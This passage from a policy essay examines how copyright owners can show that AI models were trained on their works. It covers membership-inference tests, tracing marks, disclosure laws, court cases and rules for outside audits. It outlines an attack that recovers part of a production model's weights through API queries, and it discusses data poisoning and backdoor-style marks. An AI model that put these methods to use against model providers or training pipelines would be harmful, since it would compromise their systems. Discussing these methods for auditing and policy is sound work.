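However, the French bill would make it irrelevant that these tests can't tell the archive's own copy of a report from another newspaper's reprint, because its presumption applies to the work, whichever copy the company used. The bill would not help against false positives caused by different articles on the same event.

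Thevenot's version would have called for independent evidence. The loss and Min-K% scores of the same article come from the same token probabilities, so their agreement adds little evidence. A positive score and server logs showing visits by the company's crawler would be much more convincing, since the two could hardly be wrong for the same reason.

Maurel goes beyond statistical evidence, suggesting that output "in the style of" an artist, such as pictures imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, could also trigger the presumption. Bodart objected that a model can learn a style without training on the artist's own works, for example from imitations and fan art.

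A negative membership test would do little to rebut the presumption, since these tests miss most single documents in large models.

### Subpoenas and disclosure in the United States

The TRAIN Act would let American owners ask for records before they have evidence that would stand up in court. The bill's full name is *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (Welch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2025). Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate in July 2025 as S. 2455, and there is a House version, H.R. 7209. The procedure would work as follows:

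1. The copyright owner swears to a "subjective good faith belief" that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of the owner's works. The owner files this declaration with a federal district court, along with a draft subpoena.
2. The court's clerk checks that the papers are in order and issues the subpoena. No judge weighs the evidence at this stage.
3. The developer has to hand over copies of the owner's works that it used for training, or records that identify them with certainty.
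4. If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied the work, unless it proves otherwise.

An owner can request records only about their own works and has to keep the records confidential. A court can penalise an owner who requests a subpoena in bad faith.

This is perhaps the best legal use for a passive test. The archive wouldn't need a valid p-value, because its declaration concerns what it honestly believes. Even a modest membership score would help show that the belief had a basis. If the test gave a false positive, the company would have to search its records, and the search could clear it.

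Under the French bill, evidence about the model triggers the presumption, whereas under the TRAIN Act a refusal to answer does. A company that never used the archive's articles could therefore avoid the American presumption by complying. One amendment at the Assemblée nationale would bring the French bill closer to the TRAIN Act. An author could ask a provider how it had used their works in training, and a refusal or 60 days of silence would trigger the presumption.

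The TRAIN Act also has gaps. It does not require companies to keep training records, so a company that deleted them might have little to disclose. It defines a developer as someone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a generative model. This includes companies that fine-tune someone else's model, but would seem to exclude an organisation that only collects web pages for others, as Common Crawl does. An owner who gets a complete answer still learns only that the company used the work, not that the use was illegal.

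California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires much less. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Like the European summary, California's does not have to list individual works.

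Two other required disclosures could help an owner interpret a test. The developer has to give the period in which it collected the data, so the archive would know which articles the company could have used. The developer also has to describe any cleaning or modification of the data. If this included thorough deduplication or rewriting, a failure to find a mark is weaker evidence that the company didn't use the articles.

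### How use came to light in court

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors relied on Anthropic's own records, which showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from sites such as LibGen. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A membership test would not have helped with the successful part of the claim, which concerned how the company had obtained and stored the books, because a model's behaviour can't show whether a book was bought or pirated.

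The New York Times had to make its case against OpenAI before it could see any of the company's records. Its complaint of December 2023 included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. It also cited public information about datasets, including the large share of Times text in a filtered version of Common Crawl. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had prompted the model with parts of its articles.

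That reply is relevant to how often ordinary users would see such passages, but much less to whether the model was trained on them. Under the rough formula given earlier for extraction, if each token had two equally likely options, 50,000 attempts at a 50-token passage would have less than one chance in ten billion of producing a match by luck. The formula's assumption is crude, but for passages of several hundred words the number of attempts hardly matters.

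In discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to give the other relevant evidence, so the newspapers' experts could search OpenAI's training data on computers that the company provided. By November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident. A year later, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those can show what the model reproduces for users, but the training data is better evidence of what it learned from.

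*GEMA v. OpenAI* came closest to a statistical argument. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's output and found that the models had memorised them. It ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. Extraction tests rely on the same reasoning, although the court did not calculate a probability. Lyrics are an easy case because many websites copy them, so they can appear often in a model's training data.

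None of these three cases depended on membership inference or a mark planted for tracing, and no judgment elsewhere seems to have done so. In Getty Images' British suit against Stability AI, some generated pictures contained distorted versions of Getty's ordinary visible watermark. But Stability had admitted using some Getty pictures, and Getty dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge treated the watermarks as a trade mark issue.

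Courts have had little need for these tests because discovery gives a more direct answer, but discovery can only uncover what a company has kept. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train earlier models. In a case like that, a mark with a dated commitment could help, because the evidence would be in the model and the owner's files even if the training data was gone.

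## Rules for audits by outsiders

Without a court order, an owner can test a commercial model only as far as the company's service allows. Neither the EU's summary rule nor California's disclosure law requires the company to help with the test. A rule that required help could also aid a rival who wants to copy the model, or an employer looking for traces of a patient's records. These risks depend on what the company would have to provide and to whom.

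### Token probabilities or a controlled test

Companies currently widen or narrow access to their models as they like. GPT-4's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Claude 3's returned no probabilities, according to *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026). Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Google's Gemini models as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. An archive whose test relied on these probabilities would have been unable to run it on the newer models.

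Lists of this kind were never ideal for audits. They give probabilities for the model's own answer and the most likely alternatives, but an owner needs the probability of every token in a text the owner supplies. The archive would have to submit an article one token at a time and look for the real next token in each list. The lists would usually omit the least likely tokens, which Min-K% relies on.

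*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes that auditors should at least be able to query the model in any AI audit, partly because this carries less risk than deeper access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also see weights, training data and documentation, with security safeguards. Both works concern AI audits in general. There is a strong case for giving auditors more than the model's answers when they test for training data, because most of the sensitive tests need the model's output probabilities.

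*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) provides the best argument against open access. A language model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens by multiplying a much shorter internal list of h numbers by a fixed table of weights. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts an attacker tries. Once the attacker has more than h full lists, the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones, which reveals h. Further algebra recovers the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

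Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries to recover the whole table from two older OpenAI models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only h, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The table is a small part of a model, but Carlini and colleagues worry that later attacks could recover more.

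A controlled test service would avoid most of this risk. The attack requires scores for thousands of tokens after the same prompt, which the attackers obtained through a feature that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An audit requires only one probability at each position of the owner's text. If that text contains a random code, the service could score the real code and the decoys internally and return only the real code's rank, from which the owner can calculate the p-value.

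The owner would then have to trust the company to test the right model and report the rank honestly. A neutral body could run the service instead, and include some strings whose correct result it already knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to leading systems is still at the developer's discretion, so the law would probably have to require developers to cooperate with such a service.

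Companies could also make passive tests more reliable. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) recommends that they report which data they trained on and reserve comparable data that they never use. If a company held back a random tenth of each type of text, testers would have a matched baseline, provided the company never trained on that tenth.

### Secret marks, a register or a public standard

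Putting a random code under the archive's own articles harms nobody and seems to break no law. The law is less clear on marks that make a model misbehave. *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside*, an article on the consumer-technology site Gadget Review, which is not a legal authority, suggests that US and UK computer-fraud laws could in theory apply to data poisoning, though enforcement is uncertain.

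*Protective Poison*, from the Allard School of Law, discusses Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter pictures to spoil models trained on them. AI companies are arguably responsible for the accuracy of their models, but the public also has to live with unreliable models if the companies fail to repair them. This objection to poisoning applies to a white-square backdoor but hardly at all to a random code, so a rule could reasonably protect only marks that don't affect a model's ordinary behaviour.

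A trainer who finds an odd string still can't tell whether it is a harmless mark or part of an attack. Owners and trainers could handle this in several ways:

- **Secret marks.** This is how most tracing methods work now. Secrecy makes a mark hard to filter out, and the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumes a large, private set of keys. But secrecy also gives a real attacker an excuse, since anyone caught planting a backdoor can say it was for an audit.
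- **A confidential register.** A neutral office could store each mark, check that it is harmless and make sure that no two owners use the same one. A trainer who found something suspicious could ask whether it was registered. The risk is that a trainer asks about every odd string and deletes the ones the office confirms. The office could answer only when the trainer shows that the string changes the model's behaviour, which a harmless mark shouldn't do.
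- **A public standard.** If every site put its code in the same place, trainers could recognise the codes as harmless. They could also delete them all with one line of software, so a standard needs a duty to leave them in.

The European Parliament's non-binding March resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), comes closest to the last option. It suggests letting owners watermark their works and requiring AI providers to keep the watermarks unaltered and offer tools to search for them in training material.

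The European Commission's reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), instead describes a study of a register of rights reservations that would recognise works by digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is computed from the content, so the owner doesn't have to change the work, and a curator could check for it before training. However, the fingerprint leaves no trace in the model, so the owner can't use it to test whether the curator complied.

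The options differ mainly in who bears the risk of a mistake. If marks are secret, the trainer may leave a real poisoning attack in the data for fear of destroying evidence. Under a public standard, a trainer who ignores the duty to preserve marks may remove all of the owner's. A confidential register divides the risk more evenly, but somebody has to pay for the office that runs it and trust that office.

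### When removing a mark could be unlawful

Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the intentional removal of copyright management information, such as a work's title, its author's name or its terms of use. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a signature on a painting. The statute also covers identifying numbers that refer to such information. A visible code beside the byline, linked to the archive's terms, might therefore qualify, but a hidden code that gives readers no information about ownership is less likely to.

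The owner also has to show that the company removed the mark intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or conceal infringement. That is difficult if routine deduplication deleted a mark nobody had noticed. Publishing a mark's format would make knowledge easier to prove but would also make the mark easier to remove.

Bersh (2026) argues in *Beyond Infringement* that section 1202 is already too broad for language models. Training necessarily separates copyright management information from the text, and courts have applied the intent requirement so loosely that it gives companies little protection. Courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence either, although the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did. Statutory damages start at $2,500 per violation, so violations involving 40,000 articles could lead to $100 million in damages.

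Bersh proposes limiting liability to outputs that exactly match training data. Under that limit, deleting a mark during training would not by itself create liability. *Doe v. GitHub*, argued before a federal appeals court in February 2026, raises the question of whether the output has to be identical.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive has a similar rule on electronic rights information. The rule covers codes that represent this information, and it too requires knowledge. Both legal systems separately protect technical measures that restrict access or copying. A tracing mark restricts neither, so it probably doesn't count as such a measure.

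Removing suspect data looks like legitimate security work when it shows none of the signs of bad faith described earlier, such as cleaning only one publisher's articles. A fair rule could let trainers remove whatever they suspect, provided they keep the original file and record the reason. The test would no longer work for the owner, who could still find the evidence in the company's records.

### Whose records may someone test?

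Membership inference began as an attack on the privacy of people in a dataset. Kong and colleagues note that Britain's data-protection authority and NIST both treat it as a threat to confidentiality. For example, revealing that a model was trained on a patient's record from a cancer clinic discloses that the patient went there, while the same finding about a match report harms nobody.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a strong test for whether a text was used in fine-tuning. The test takes the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong and measures whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct token. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14% of the training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

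If an employer had a copy of an employee's record and thought there was a 1% chance that it came from the clinic's dataset, a positive result at those rates would raise the probability to 59%. The employer would need only the record and access to the model's output probabilities, so having a copy of a text can't be enough to give someone the right to test it.

The hospital can legitimately ask whether a company used its dataset without permission. It can test a thousand records together and get one answer, without learning or publishing anything about a particular patient. A patient who wants to know about a single record would do better to ask the company and have a data-protection authority check the answer, because a test of the model would miss most records.

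This division also eases the conflict with differential privacy. A guarantee that protects each patient separately may still let the hospital detect that its whole collection was used. If the guarantee covered the whole collection, the company's records would be the only reliable evidence.

### Single owners, collecting societies and neutral bodies

Large owners have a statistical advantage that no access rule removes. In the earlier coin-flip example, a 51% win rate over 40,000 pairs puts the archive four standard deviations above chance. A writer with the same win rate but only 100 pairs can expect to be 0.2 standard deviations above chance.

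A collecting society, which manages rights for many creators, could pool 400 such writers and match the archive, though the result wouldn't show whose work the company had used. If the company used only half the members' work, the expected result would drop to two standard deviations.

Near-copies are also a bigger problem for individuals than for a society that represents every copy's author. Because of near-copies, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) rejects a positive score as proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. But a musician with one song still wants to know whether a model was trained on it, and *AudioTrace* (2026) tries to answer that question with a test for single recordings.

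The Parliament wants the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences open to individual creators and small firms. Payment under such a licence needn't depend on each author proving use. CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs* summarises a study by the EU's intellectual property office, which warns that smaller owners may be excluded from fair deals without standard practices and transparent rates. Some authors don't want their work used at any price, and the Parliament insists that a licence must respect their refusal.

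A neutral body could serve all these owners. The Parliament suggests the EU's intellectual property office as a trusted intermediary that would tell owners when a company had used their work. Such a body could keep owners' marks secret and run tests without giving the public access to the model's probabilities. It could also see how many owners were testing the same model, which no single owner can.

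### When thousands of owners test one model

If 10,000 owners whose work a company never used each run a test with a false positive rate of 1%, about 100 will get a positive result. The other 9,900 will probably say nothing, so the public will hear only the accusations. Because every owner tests the same model, the results may also be correlated, and an unusual model could produce far more than 100 false positives.

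The simplest correction is again to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 1% by 10,000 gives a threshold of one in a million, which would keep the chance of any false accusation among the 10,000 tests at 1% or less. A long random code can meet this threshold, but the invisible-character test cannot because its minimum p-value is 0.01. The correction also favours owners with more data. With a 51% win rate, an owner needs about 13,500 pairs for an even chance of passing the 1% threshold, and about 56,500 for one in a million.

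Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to pick out suspicious documents. A neutral body could apply it to owners. It would sort the m p-values from lowest to highest, then find the largest k for which

k-th lowest p-value ≤ k · q / m

and flag the first k owners. Here q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 10,000 owners and q = 5%, it could flag 400 owners if the 400th p-value was at most 0.002. If the method's assumptions held, no more than about 5% of those flagged would be wrong on average.

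Those assumptions are hard to meet. The auditor needs token probabilities, some documents whose membership status is already known, and non-members that are comparable to the documents under test. In one of the framework's case studies, the members are books published by 2021 and the non-members are books from 2023, so the objection about dates that applies to other benchmarks applies here too.

The number of known non-members also matters because it limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 of them, the minimum is 0.001. If 10,000 owners were tested, at least 200 would need to reach that minimum before the procedure could flag anyone, so it would miss an author who was the only one wronged.

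The procedure also makes each owner's result depend on everyone else's, which would be awkward in court. Niu and colleagues think their lists could support legal action, but a list in which 5% of the entries may be wrong seems better suited to deciding whose work to look for in the company's records. The stricter threshold seems more suitable for any accusation that rests on the test alone.

### Records kept by the trainer

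A search of the training data can find a single article even if no test of the model would detect it. The Parliament wants providers to list every protected work they used. The Commission recommends only that providers voluntarily answer owners' questions about works on particular web domains. Some companies say such searches are impossible, but Maurel replies that companies are responsible for tracing their materials, as in other industries.

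| Record | What an owner could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable index | Whether the data contains a passage or a close copy | The company could leave sources out |
| Dataset held by a third party | The same, and how the company cleaned the data | Another copy of private and copyrighted material to protect |
| Verified training log | Whether the listed data produced this model | Very large, and tested only on small models |

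An index would cost owners the least to use of these. Companies fear that it would reveal their training data to rivals, but the index could limit each owner to searches for their own work. A dated commitment to the dataset would stop a company from editing it after a complaint, though it wouldn't show that the dataset was complete on that date.

A training log can help auditors check completeness, because forged steps usually leave detectable errors. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding a different valid batch with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

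Spot checks again work better for owners of many articles. If a company trained a model in a million steps and hid one article in one of them, an inspector who repeated 1,000 steps chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it. If the company hid 40,000 articles in separate steps, the inspector would reach about 40.

Outside tests are still useful for checking these records. The archive could put a random code on several hundred pages and later search the company's index for those pages. If the index contained none of them but the model ranked the code first among a million random codes, the index would almost certainly be incomplete, unless the company had trained on copies that the search missed. The company couldn't avoid this finding by deleting its records, and the archive wouldn't need a test sensitive enough to detect every article.

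### AI companies as data owners

AI companies have the same problem when rivals train on their models' outputs. Niu and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether a competitor fine-tuned a model on its private reasoning data. Such a company can watermark huge amounts of text automatically, so it has far more statistical power than most publishers. But the most sensitive tests require access to the rival's token probabilities, which gives the company a reason to support an access rule it might otherwise resist.

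A chatbot company's legal claim may be different. The Parliament wants content generated entirely by AI to remain ineligible for copyright, so the company would probably have to rely on its terms of service or on trade-secret law. A watermark test could also mislead the company. If the archive's journalists used its watermarked chatbot to rewrite their articles, a rival that trained only on the archive's pages could test positive.
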